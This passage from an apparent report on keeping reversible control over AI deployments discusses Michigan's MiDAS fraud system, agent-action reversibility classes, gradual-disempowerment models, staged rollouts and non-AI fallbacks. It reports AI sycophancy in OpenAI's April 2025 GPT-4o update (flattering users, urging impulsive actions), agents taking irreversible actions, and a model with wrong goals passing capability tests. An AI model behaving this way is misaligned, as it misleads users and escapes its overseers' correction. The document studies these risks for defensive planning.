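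That is still a very poor result for human involvement. In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a quarter, which could make someone appear to have worked in weeks when they had not. Staff who relied on the same averages had little chance of noticing the error. However, the agency reversed such cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, so a reversal does not prove that the claimant was honest.

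The agency's director could order a stop. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, the director received updates at least every two weeks and could approve any change. A lawyer who headed the policy unit testified that he had recommended against the fraud logic trees and that nobody acted on his advice, although it is unclear from the record which of two directors he told. FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016) reported that the backlog of appeals peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, though MiDAS may not have caused all of it. The director ordered the agency to switch off automatic fraud decisions around August 2015, after staff warned her that the system was finding fraud too often.

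The court was deciding whether the case should go to trial, so it read the evidence in the plaintiffs' favour. An appeal court later criticised the system sharply but held that the agency's leaders should not have to face a jury (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*).

So it took 22 months to stop an error far larger than the one at the benefits office, even though stopping it required only an instruction. Correcting the harm took much longer. The agency expected to finish reviewing old cases in July 2017, almost two years after the stop. The state settled a class action for $20 million in October 2022, seven years after the claimants sued (State of Michigan, 2022). A court approved the settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024).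 An earlier ruling had excluded anyone from whom the state first took money before 9 March 2015.

The agency also kept the rest of MiDAS. It began working on a $78 million replacement in 2022, and Bridge Michigan reported that the new system would take two years to put into operation once the contract was final. A dependence review should list each function separately, because Michigan could stop automatic fraud findings in a day but needed years to replace the system around them. MiDAS also set up payment plans and intercepted tax refunds automatically, so an order that stopped only new findings could have left it collecting money on the old ones.

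The review should also have covered legal duties, which the agency could have asked about before launch. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told the agency that an automated system may not make fraud determinations. The agency replied that it could find no such limit in the rules, and the department formally found a violation that November.

### Limits on how much the system takes over

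If the way back is too long, the organisation can limit what it hands over. The simplest limit is a cap on the share of decisions left to AI. At the benefits office, this also protects the ability to train recruits. With the same assumptions about recruitment and training as before, the figures are:

| Caseworkers kept | Share of claims AI decides | Time to reach 45 caseworkers |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 10% | None |
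| 23 | 54% | 12 months |
| 12 | 76% | 18 months |
| 6 | 88% | 24 months |
| 3 | 94% | 30 months |
| 0 | 100% | Nobody left to train recruits |

Cutting from 23 caseworkers to 12 adds six months to the time needed to return to human caseworkers, as does cutting from six to three, but the first cut saves 11 salaries and the second only three. The last cuts save the least money for the delay they add, and they are the easiest to overlook because the AI's share rises by only six percentage points. An office that could tolerate an 18-month return would cap the AI's share at 76 per cent.

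A cap is easy to meet on paper if caseworkers accept whatever the system recommends. Under a loosely worded cap, the MiDAS cases with "some level of staff involvement" would have counted as human decisions. The office should count a decision as human only if the caseworker made it before seeing the system's answer. It should also give caseworkers a mixture of claims, because people who see only unusual claims will get out of practice with ordinary ones.

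An organisation can also cap the number of critical functions that depend on one model. If an office uses the same model to decide claims, sort appeals and read complaints, a man whose claim it misreads will probably have his appeal misread too, and stopping the model would halt all three services. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make the same point about whole societies, where institutions that share a model may fail together. The cap should apply to the underlying model, since two suppliers may sell products built on the same one. Contracts should therefore require suppliers to disclose which model they use. Running several models costs more and gives staff more to learn, so a small office might do better to leave appeals to people.

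A third limit forbids closing the human channel, such as a telephone line or a counter, before a set date. The date should depend on how long harm could take to appear. If harm could take five years to appear, the office should not close its telephone line after two because few people ring, since those few may be the people for whom the forms don't work. The staff who answer also need the power to reopen a decision. When people rang Michigan's collection unit with questions about the decision itself, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, and the head of the unit had no power to stop collections.

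All these limits cost money, and an organisation whose competitors accept none of them will feel pressure to drop its own.

### Actions that an AI agent cannot take back

An AI agent, which acts by operating other software, can do irreversible damage in a single step, so a cap on its share of the work is not enough. An organisation can require a person's approval before the agent does anything that nobody could undo. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort agents' actions into five reversibility classes for this purpose:

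| Class | What it covers | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The agent can restore a recorded earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable equivalent at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
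| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

An action that the classifier does not recognise counts as R4. An action counts as R1 only if the agent has both a log of what changed and the authority to restore the old state without anyone's help.

Waghmare and Sufi then tested whether simple undo procedures work. In one test, an agent edited a file and someone else later edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed the agent's edit but also erased the other person's work in all four versions of the test. A procedure that merged the changes kept the later work, although it left a person to resolve the conflict when both edits were on the same line.

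Databases and shared code had similar problems. When an agent created a database table and someone later added a row, deleting the table also deleted that row. A check against the starting state would have passed, because the database looked exactly as it had before the agent acted. In Git, a program that records the history of changes to code, when a colleague added a change after the agent's, undoing the latest change removed the colleague's from the history and left the agent's in place.

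These small tests on artificial files don't establish how often undo fails in real organisations. But they show that anyone testing an undo procedure should make some legitimate changes before running it and check that those changes survive.

The classes themselves are less settled. One of the two authors reviewed 148 of the ratings, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions, and agreed with the original class in only 75 cases, moving 67 of the other 73 to a higher class. An organisation that adopts the published ratings may therefore let agents do things that a more careful reviewer would stop.

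Requiring approval also burdens the people who must give it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 recorded runs of agents doing ordinary work and found that a gate requiring approval from R2 upwards would have produced 1,904 requests. Only 119 of the 770 runs that originally succeeded would have finished without one. People who face that many requests may well stop reading them.

Sending content to an outsider counts as R4, so a strict reading would require approval for every decision letter the benefits office sends. The office might instead require approval only for refusals, about 12,100 a year. Checking them would occupy nearly four caseworkers if each check took a quarter as long as deciding a claim. But a caseworker who reads only the form will find the same plausible reason for refusal as the system did, so someone would have to telephone the man who wrote that he was "managing" to catch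 a case like his.

### Whether dependence reaches a point of no return

Some writers argue that dependence on AI eventually becomes irreversible for whole societies. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, proposes a "reversibility threshold", beyond which institutions cannot rebuild lost human capacity through their normal processes. Past this threshold, rebuilding would need so much sustained investment that institutions would rationally spend the money on AI instead.

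In Sahoo's model, human capacity *C* changes each year according to

$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$$

Here *D* is the share of decisions that people delegate to AI, and *U* is 1 in a year when they leave their capacity unused and 0 otherwise. Sahoo sets δ at 0.08 and α at 0.09, so with full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year and about 6 per cent remains after 15 years. Sahoo puts the threshold at 15 to 20 years with these values, 40 to 50 years with gentler ones and 8 to 12 years with harsher ones.

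Capacity in Sahoo's formula can only fall or stay level, because the formula has no term for hiring or training. Sahoo is reassured that capacity reaches a threshold under all three sets of numbers, but this is not evidence that the decline would happen, because the formula assumes it. If institutions rebuilt capacity as fast as they lost it, they would never reach the threshold.

The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that US federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024 and never recovered after the financial crisis. This is a single case about budgets, and it does not isolate any effect of AI. Sahoo also describes the fall as from 86 to 52 per cent of total federal spending, which cannot be right because the total is trillions of dollars.

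In August 2026, Jedlička published a critique of the gradual-risk scenarios described by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit and colleagues. Much of it also applies to Sahoo's model. Jedlička objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. People who lose work or autonomy tend to organise, as the Luddites did against power looms in 1811 and Hollywood writers did against AI in 2023, and their resistance can slow or redirect a technology.

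This is a fair objection, and MiDAS partly supports it. Staff warnings stopped the automatic decisions there, and a lawsuit won compensation. But people resist harms they can see, and an error that refuses 120 scattered claimants a year gives them little to organise around. Jedlička also accepts that resistance can fail, that technologies can become locked in, and that humanity could lose control of AI permanently. The prediction that conflict will interrupt a gradual decline is a conjecture based on historical analogy. The existence and date of Sahoo's threshold are also conjectures.

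Sienicki and Sienicki argue that handing decisions to AI does not by itself prove that people are permanently disempowered, because they may keep the right to decide, the means of replacing the system and institutions that can revise the arrangement. Anyone who claims that the loss is permanent has to show separately how each realistic way of restoring human control disappears.

The staffing example suggests one way that could happen. As the office cuts its caseworkers, returning to human casework takes longer but remains possible until nobody is left to train recruits. Even then, the office could borrow trainers from a neighbouring office, unless its neighbours had made the same cuts. A point of no return is therefore more plausible for a whole profession than for one employer, and someone reviewing a single office would miss it unless they also counted the trainers elsewhere.

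## Rolling out in stages long enough for slow harm to show

A staged rollout lets an organisation look for harm while most of the old service is still in place. Software companies release new versions in stages, but often finish in days or weeks. That is long enough to catch a crash, but it would not have caught the wrong refusals at the benefits office.

### Planning the stages

The organisation should settle the plan before launch, because people who have seen early results may be tempted to pick the measures that look best. The plan has to cover who goes into each group, what to measure, how long each stage lasts, what would stop the rollout and who decides. For the benefits office, it might look like this:

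| Stage | Share of claims AI decides | Length | What the office could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial run | None (caseworkers decide, and the office records what the AI would have done) | 1 month | Crashes, misread forms and frequent disagreements |
| Small release | 10% | 6 months | Wrong refusals that a telephone call would reveal |
| Half release | 50% | 18 months | The first signs of extra rent arrears |
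| Wide release | 90% | At least 3 years | Slower harms, and changes in how people write claims |

A computer should choose at random which claims the AI decides. Starting with the easiest claims would limit early damage, but that stage couldn't reveal errors the AI would make on badly described ones.

At least one measure should come from outside the system. During the small release, a caseworker could telephone all of the roughly 600 people the AI refused, which would take about ten weeks if each call takes a quarter as long as deciding a claim. The caseworker would find about six wrong refusals, all involving people who describe their circumstances badly. The AI would have decided about 200 claims from such people by then, so its error rate for them would be three per hundred, above the office's ceiling of one per hundred.

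If the calls found no wrong refusals among 200 badly described claims, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 1.5 per hundred. The office would need about 300 such claims with no wrong refusals to be reasonably sure that the rate was under the ceiling, so it should extend the stage by three months. The plan should therefore require evidence that the harm is below the ceiling before the rollout widens.

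Frequent checks can also cause false alarms. If a statistical test has a 5 per cent chance of giving a false alarm when run once, running it at ten points during a stage raises the chance of at least one false alarm to about 19 per cent. The office can probably accept that risk when a false alarm leads only to a short pause, but it should set a stricter threshold for withdrawing the system.

One named person should make the decision, and the rollout should stay at its current stage until they do. Their managers should not judge them on how fast the system spreads.

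### Why a few weeks are not enough

Slow harm takes time to build up and often nobody records it, whereas a crash usually happens soon after someone starts using a faulty program and is recorded in a log. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) note in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* that many business experiments run for days or weeks, partly because firms want quick results. Many firms call an experiment "long-run" as soon as it reaches statistical significance.

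An experiment at Pandora, a music service that plays advertisements between songs, shows how much a short test can miss. Pandora randomly assigned almost 35 million listeners to hear different numbers of advertisements and kept them in the same groups for 21 months. The group with the most advertisements heard 84 per cent more per hour than the group with the fewest. Its members gradually listened less, and the effect took 12 to 15 months to mostly level off. A test lasting a month or two could have understated the effect by a factor of three.

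The right length for a stage also depends on which outcome is measured. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening took more than a year to settle but paid subscriptions took less than six months. An organisation should therefore set the length of a stage by the slowest outcome it cares about. For the benefits office, that would be lost tenancies, and the office could ask a housing agency how long after a missed payment a tenancy is usually lost.

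### How many people, and for how long

Suppose a third of the 120 people whom the office wrongly refuses each year fall seriously behind on rent. That is 40 people among 40,000 claimants, or 0.1 per cent. If 1.0 per cent of claimants would be behind on rent anyway, the office has to detect a rise from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent.

The number of people it needs in each group, with and without the system, is approximately

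$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the rate without the system and *p*<sub>2</sub> is the rate with it. The 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the office an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real rise. The formula gives about 163,000 people in each group. A common shortcut, which replaces the top line with 16*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>), gives 158,000. Either way, the office would need about eight years of claims.

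That calculation assumes that all the harm is already visible. Suppose instead that it takes a median of 18 months to appear and follows an exponential curve, so that the share visible after *t* months is

$$1 - 2^{-t/18}$$

A short stage then shows only a fraction of the rise. Because the formula squares the difference between the two rates, a smaller visible rise means that the office needs far more people:

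| Time since the decision | Share of the harm visible | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 4% | 109 million |
| 6 months | 21% | 3.7 million |
| 12 months | 37% | 1.2 million |
| 3 years | 75% | 287,000 |
| No limit | 100% | 163,000 |

Even these figures are optimistic, because they hold only if everyone enters the study on the first day. If claims arrive evenly over an 18-month stage, the office will have seen only 28 per cent of the harm by the end. It can see more by following the same claimants for longer before it widens the rollout.

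The curve is only an illustration. At Pandora, more than a quarter of the final effect on listening appeared in the first month, compared with 4 per cent on this curve. But a single benefits office could not detect such a small rise in rent arrears within a few years under any plausible curve. It could combine its results with those of other offices that use the same system, as long as they all record arrears in the same way.

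The telephone calls do much better, finding the error in six months among only 2,000 claims, because they detect wrong refusals directly rather than through their consequences. But they can only find the kind of error that the caller asks about, while rent arrears could reveal any error that leaves claimants poorer, including one that nobody had thought of. The office should use both measures, since each raises *q*, the chance of discovering harm in time, which determines how much a way back is worth.

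### Separating habits from immediate effects

Running an experiment for longer doesn't always reveal a slow change, because a system's immediate effects can hide its gradual effects on people. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes how Google dealt with this problem when studying whether people who see poor advertisements in search results learn to ignore them. Changing the advertisements also affects clicks immediately, and that effect varies with the season and with other changes to the system. Even small variations were enough to hide the change in people's habits.

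They solved this by showing two groups different advertisements, usually for about three months, and then showing both groups the same ones. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned. Because this method gave no result until the end of that period, they also showed the new advertisements to a fresh random set of people each day. The fresh group saw the same kind of advertisements as the long-exposed group, so any difference in clicking between them again came from learning. Across ten changes to the system, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, roughly along exponential curves.

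Google then cut the number of advertisements on its mobile search pages by about half over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues, who worked on the team responsible, report that the cut benefited both users and the business.

The benefits office could use the same method on its own staff. After six months, it could give the same batch of claims to caseworkers who have been using the AI and to caseworkers who haven't, and ask both groups to decide them without it. If the AI users do worse, the office is losing skill, even if its output looks as good as ever.

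### Holdout groups

A holdout group is a set of people or sites that the organisation keeps without the system so that it can measure the system's effects by comparison. In the wide release, the holdout is the 10 per cent of claims that still go to caseworkers. That is 4,000 claims a year, enough to keep five caseworkers in practice.

A holdout can last for many years. Since 2013, Facebook has shown almost no advertisements to a random group of users, who made up 0.5 per cent of the total in 2022. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2024) surveyed 53,166 people with and without advertisements in 13 countries. They offered each person a sum of money to give up Facebook for a month, and some of the offers were real. The median amount people wanted was $31.04 with advertisements and $31.95 without them, a difference small enough to be due to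 chance. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta, Facebook's owner, and held a financial interest in it.

People who saw advertisements spent 9.4 per cent less time on Facebook, so a company that judged users' welfare by time spent would have concluded that the advertisements were harming them.

The survey represented only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so it would have missed anyone whom the advertisements had already driven away. This could matter, because Goli and colleagues attribute about 40 per cent of the lost listening at Pandora to people who had stopped using the service. To avoid this gap, the benefits office should follow everyone it first assigned to each group, including those who give up on claiming.

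### Switching sites in random order

An agency with several offices can use a stepped-wedge design. Every office starts without the system, and the offices switch to it in a random order on set dates until all have it. At each point, researchers compare offices that have switched with those that have not, and adjust for changes that affect all of them, such as a recession.

Facebook's early growth resembled this design, except that the order was not random. Between February 2004 and September 2006, Facebook opened to one set of US colleges after another. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combined the opening dates for 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to a student health survey. After Facebook arrived, students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations, equivalent to a rise in the share of students with depression from 25 to 27 per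 cent. The effect grew with exposure over the two and a half years the data covered.

More selective colleges got Facebook first, and students at the earliest colleges already had worse mental health. Braghieri and colleagues therefore had to assume that mental health at the colleges would have followed similar trends without Facebook. They checked this in several ways, but rolling Facebook out in a random order would have made the assumption much safer. The survey also relied on students' own reports and did not ask whether they used Facebook.

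The study appeared 16 years after Facebook opened to the general public, when undoing the rollout was no longer realistic. Facebook had staggered its rollout because it had limited server capacity, wanted to seem exclusive and wanted to keep users among people they already knew. It did not stagger the rollout to look for harm, but the health survey was already running twice a year, so someone could have planned the comparison in 2004.

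A stepped wedge can also finish before slow harm shows, and the comparison group disappears when the last office switches. Suppose six offices switch one month apart. When the last one switches, the first will have used the system for only five months, and on the 18-month curve, less than a fifth of the harm from its earliest decisions will be visible. If they switch six months apart, more than two-thirds will be visible by then. The agency should also keep a small holdout after the last switch.

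### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A rollout can go wrong even when the developer has tested the update and can reverse it, as happened with GPT-4o, a model behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update that turned out to be sycophantic. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

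Before launch, OpenAI had run automated evaluations, safety tests, hands-on checks by experts and a trial with a small number of users. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations used in launch decisions measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called wrong.

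Part of the problem was that OpenAI had used the same kind of evidence to train and test the model. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI then judged the model partly by those ratings in the trial. In its earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term feedback and did not fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

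OpenAI had completed the rollout by 25 April, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday 27 April, it could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

The reversal was quick, but conditions were favourable. The flattery was obvious enough for users to complain within days, and the old version was ready to use. Going back one version was also far easier than OpenAI's later withdrawal of GPT-4o itself, which many users resisted. If the update had made people slightly more dependent on ChatGPT's advice over a year, two days of monitoring would probably have shown only satisfied users.

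OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when trial results look good, and to add an early testing phase for volunteers in some cases. The first change addresses the mistake it made in April. The second may help less with slow harm, because volunteers may differ from ordinary users and a short phase could end before the harm appears, however many people join.

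OpenAI also thought that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have combined to cause the problem. Testing each change separately can miss this. A holdout group that skips a whole series of updates, except security fixes, could reveal their combined effect.

### Staged releases of frontier models

OpenAI had tried a much slower release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generates text. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the company released progressively larger versions and used the time between them to study risks and benefits. OpenAI published the smallest version in February and larger ones in May and August. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the full model's release to 5 November.

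During the staged release, outside researchers studied whether people believed the model's text, whether extremists could adapt it for propaganda and whether software could detect it. In its August update, OpenAI said it might change its plans for the full model in response to a partner's findings or malicious use of the version it had just released. In November, OpenAI reported that people rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the previous version's (6.91 out of 10 compared with 6.72), and that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

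Careful staging made sense because OpenAI could not take the model back once people had downloaded it. But more than five groups had replicated GPT-2 by August, so OpenAI could not fully control the timing. Each stage also tested a different model, and nine months with a smaller version can reveal how people misuse such models, but not what effects the largest one will have after years of use.

GPT-6 Astra reached the public much faster. OpenAI gave a limited set of organisations access from 3 September and promised it to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days" (*GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). It was the first model OpenAI had classed as "Critical" for cyber capabilities, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. These restrictions can prevent misuse, but a few days between groups is too short for slow harm to show.

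Tests of a model's abilities do not fill that gap. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could succeed about half the time on tasks that take skilled people at least 16 hours. A model with slightly wrong goals could score just as well on such tests.

Developers are under commercial pressure to keep their stages short, so an organisation that adopts a model has to run its own stages. It should also ask the supplier to announce every update. If the model changes halfway through an 18-month stage, the organisation will have tested two systems for nine months each, and will have to decide how far the results from the first apply to the second.

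### When the comparison fails

Effects can spread from one group to the other. If charities coach all their clients to write for the AI, the claims in the holdout will change too. If caseworkers see the AI's decisions and begin to copy them, both groups will contain the same mistakes, and the comparison will show no difference. Assigning whole offices instead of individual claims reduces this problem. It also measures how people affect each other, as in the Facebook study, where a student's mental health could suffer because of how classmates used the site. But the result is less precise, because claimants at one office share a job market and a housing market, so 1,000 people from one office provide less information than 1,000 from many.

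A measure can also share the system's error, as the thumbs-up ratings did. If the benefits office buys a second AI system to score the quality of decisions, and that system reads the same forms as the first, it will probably miss the same wrong refusals. Before relying on its scores, the office should test it on refusals that caseworkers have already found by telephone to be wrong.

The most serious objection to a holdout is that it withholds a benefit, in this case a decision within a day. The office will know within a month that the AI is faster, and it may then seem cruel to make 4,000 people a year wait six weeks for a caseworker. But slow harm takes longer to appear than the gain in speed, so an office that ends its holdout as soon as the benefit is clear will end it too early to find that harm. The people whose cases the AI decides also take a risk, because it may wrongly refuse them.

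The office can make the holdout less unfair without giving it up. It could pay for enough caseworkers to decide the holdout's claims within two weeks, and choose a new holdout each year so that the same people do not keep waiting. Yearly replacement works when harm follows from a single decision, but not for a companion chatbot whose effects may build up over years. The office should also let anyone in urgent need have the faster decision, but still count them in the holdout when it analyses the results. Otherwise the holdout would lose its neediest members and look better off than it was.

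## Keeping a non-AI fallback that works

The caseworkers who decide a holdout group's claims could also take over if the office had to stop its AI system, provided there are enough of them and they can work without it. An organisation can't know whether a plan to "switch to manual" works until its staff have tried it.

A benefits office might have 100 caseworkers who decide 10,000 claims a month. If an AI system lets 20 caseworkers do the same work, the office saves 80 salaries. But if the system then stops, those 20 can decide only 2,000 claims a month at the old speed, and the backlog grows by 8,000 claims a month.

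### Turning a plan into a fallback

The office needs everything in the first column below, and each item can exist only on paper:

| Part of the fallback | On paper | In working order |
|---|---|---|
| Service floor | "Maintain essential services" | Decide the 3,000 most urgent claims each month within two weeks, and make provisional payments on the rest |
| Trigger | "In the event of a serious failure" | The duty manager stops the system after four hours without decisions, or when telephone calls find more than one wrong refusal per hundred badly described claims |
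| People | A list of job titles | At least 30 named caseworkers who have decided claims without AI in the past three months |
| Records and equipment | "Staff will use existing systems" | Claim forms, case notes and a payment screen that staff can open when the AI is off |
| Drills | A signed annual review | Dated results showing how many claims staff decided, how many they got wrong and what broke |

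The floor, meaning the minimum work the office must be able to do without AI, comes first because it determines how many people the office needs. Deciding 3,000 urgent claims a month takes 30 caseworkers, so an office that keeps only 20 has no working fallback, however good its drills are. The trigger for switching to the fallback needs a number because an error that surfaces slowly, unlike an outage, gives no obvious moment to act.

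Suppose the manager runs a drill by switching the AI system off at nine one morning without warning. Thirty caseworkers should decide about 140 claims that day, but they decide only 60. The AI supplier's software holds the claimants' letters, and nobody can open them until the afternoon. Four caseworkers can no longer log in to the payment screen. The office can fix both problems and repeat the drill. Someone should also check a sample of the decisions, since caseworkers in a hurry could reach 140 by approving everything. An inspector should ask to see the worst drill result on file and what the office changed afterwards.

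A one-day drill can't show whether the staff could work without AI for months. Outages usually end within days, but a supplier might need months to correct a value error, and people who can work overtime for a week can't do it for half a year. The office should therefore run part of the service without AI for several weeks at least once.

A second AI system may help when the first supplier has an outage, but it is not a non-AI fallback. If both systems learned from the same past decisions and read the same forms, the second will probably also refuse the man who wrote that he was "managing". Ordinary software, such as a database or a payment program, can be part of the fallback. The office should check for AI in less obvious places, such as the program that sorts scanned letters, and switch it off during drills too.

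### Hospitals that lost their computers

Hospitals have had to work without their usual systems at short notice, although what they lost was mostly ordinary software. On 18 and 19 July 2024, a problem with an update involving CrowdStrike's security software disrupted banks, airlines and hospitals, and US hospitals lost services and electronic medical records. According to Healthcare Brew's *Hospital services shut down following CrowdStrike outage* (2024), Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, cancelled its elective and non-emergency surgery. Cancelling care that can wait is an example of using a service floor, the minimum service to maintain during a failure. Early reports like this one can't show how well emergency care worked during the outage.

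Better evidence about patients comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals block access to an organisation's computers and demand money to restore it. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, a public insurance programme mainly for older people. According to their abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), deaths in hospital rose by 34 to 38 per cent among patients who were already there when an attack began. The number of patients treated fell by 17 to 24 per cent in the first week and recovered within three weeks.

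An earlier draft by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. It compares their patients with those at other hospitals in the same state or at hospitals attacked later. Depending on the comparison, deaths in hospital rose by 21 or 36 per cent, which is about 8 or 12 extra deaths per 1,000 patients. The lower estimate narrowly missed the usual standard for ruling out chance. The draft found no similar rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge, so some of these patients might have died soon even without an attack.

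The attacked hospitals lost equipment and records, and their Medicare revenue from outpatient imaging fell by 44 per cent in the first week, but they did not lose clinical staff compared with the other hospitals. The study can't show which losses caused the deaths, but it suggests that a fallback can fail even when all the staff turn up for work. A benefits office that kept its caseworkers but couldn't open its case files would have a similar problem.

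Neighbouring hospitals took in nearly all the displaced emergency patients, and McGlave and colleagues found no rise in deaths among those hospitals' own patients. A benefits office might also be able to send urgent claims to a neighbouring office, unless that office has had to stop using the same AI model.

### Whether people can still do the work

The hospital staff still knew how to treat patients. People who have worked with AI for years may have lost some of their ability to work without it, and how much seems to depend on the kind of work.

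Casner, Geven and colleagues, in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested airline pilots with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots could still read instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). Casner told Inside Science that the most worrying problems appeared when crews had to keep track of the whole situation in their heads. How well pilots retain these skills may depend on how actively they follow the flight while the automation is running.

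In the benefits office, entering a decision is like handling the controls, and noticing that a form makes no sense is closer to the mental work. A drill with only simple claims would therefore test the skill staff are most likely to have kept.

A more direct test comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Some doctors now use AI that marks possible growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the examinations they did without AI in the three months afterwards.

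This result is weaker than it first appears. The patients differed somewhat between the two periods, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The average number of adenomas per examination also fell, but the drop could be due to chance. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of the evidence on AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence that doctors lose skill after using AI.

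A larger Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 per cent of examinations before using AI and in 30.0 per cent after stopping. Six doctors did worse than before, five did better and two stayed about the same. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest loss.

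The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, caseworkers who switch between AI and unaided work several times a week might do the unaided work less well, and performance might be worst in the first days of a fallback. The office can check this by recording errors each day during its longer drills.

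Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in unaided detection over three years, which the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a reassuring signal. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that the experience doctors gain over three years could hide a loss of skill.

### How much practice is enough

Nobody has measured how much unaided practice an office needs. A figure that may appear in proposals comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, who calculate that doing 20 per cent of tasks without AI preserves 92 per cent more capability. This is the output of a model in which human capability *H*, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes according to

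$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha(H+\varepsilon)(1-H)(1-D) - \beta H D$$

The first term is learning, which happens only on the share of work people still do themselves, 1 − *D*. The second is forgetting, which grows with the share they delegate, *D*. The speeds of learning and forgetting are α and β, and ε is a small allowance for people who have to restart from almost nothing. In a second equation, people delegate more when the AI is better than they are.

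With a highly capable AI and no required practice, people's capability in the simulation settles at 0.159. With 20 per cent practice, it settles at 0.305, which is 92 per cent higher but still less than a third of full capability. The 92 per cent is the increase over the result without practice, not the share of skill preserved. People had to do 40 per cent of their work without AI to pass 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues treat as resilient.

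The inputs are also rough. For aviation, Park and colleagues use a study in which 38 per cent of pilots failed certain awareness tasks, and treat that result as a 38 per cent fall in average capability. They accept that the evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the model's prediction of a sudden collapse at a certain level of AI capability, which they call a hypothesis. They estimate that practice lowers productivity by about 20 per cent on days without AI. At the larger benefits office the loss would be 80 per cent, because a caseworker decides 500 claims a month with AI and 100 without.

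Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, considers what happens if an organisation cuts its AI use after skill has already collapsed. His model concerns the capacity to solve unfamiliar problems, *z*:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = \eta s z^{\gamma}(1-z) - \rho(1-s)z, \qquad \gamma > 1$$

Here *s* is how much investigating people do for themselves, η is how fast this builds capacity, and ρ is how fast capacity decays without it. The important assumption is that γ is greater than 1, which means people learn very slowly once little capacity is left, because the mentors and working routines that would help them have gone too.

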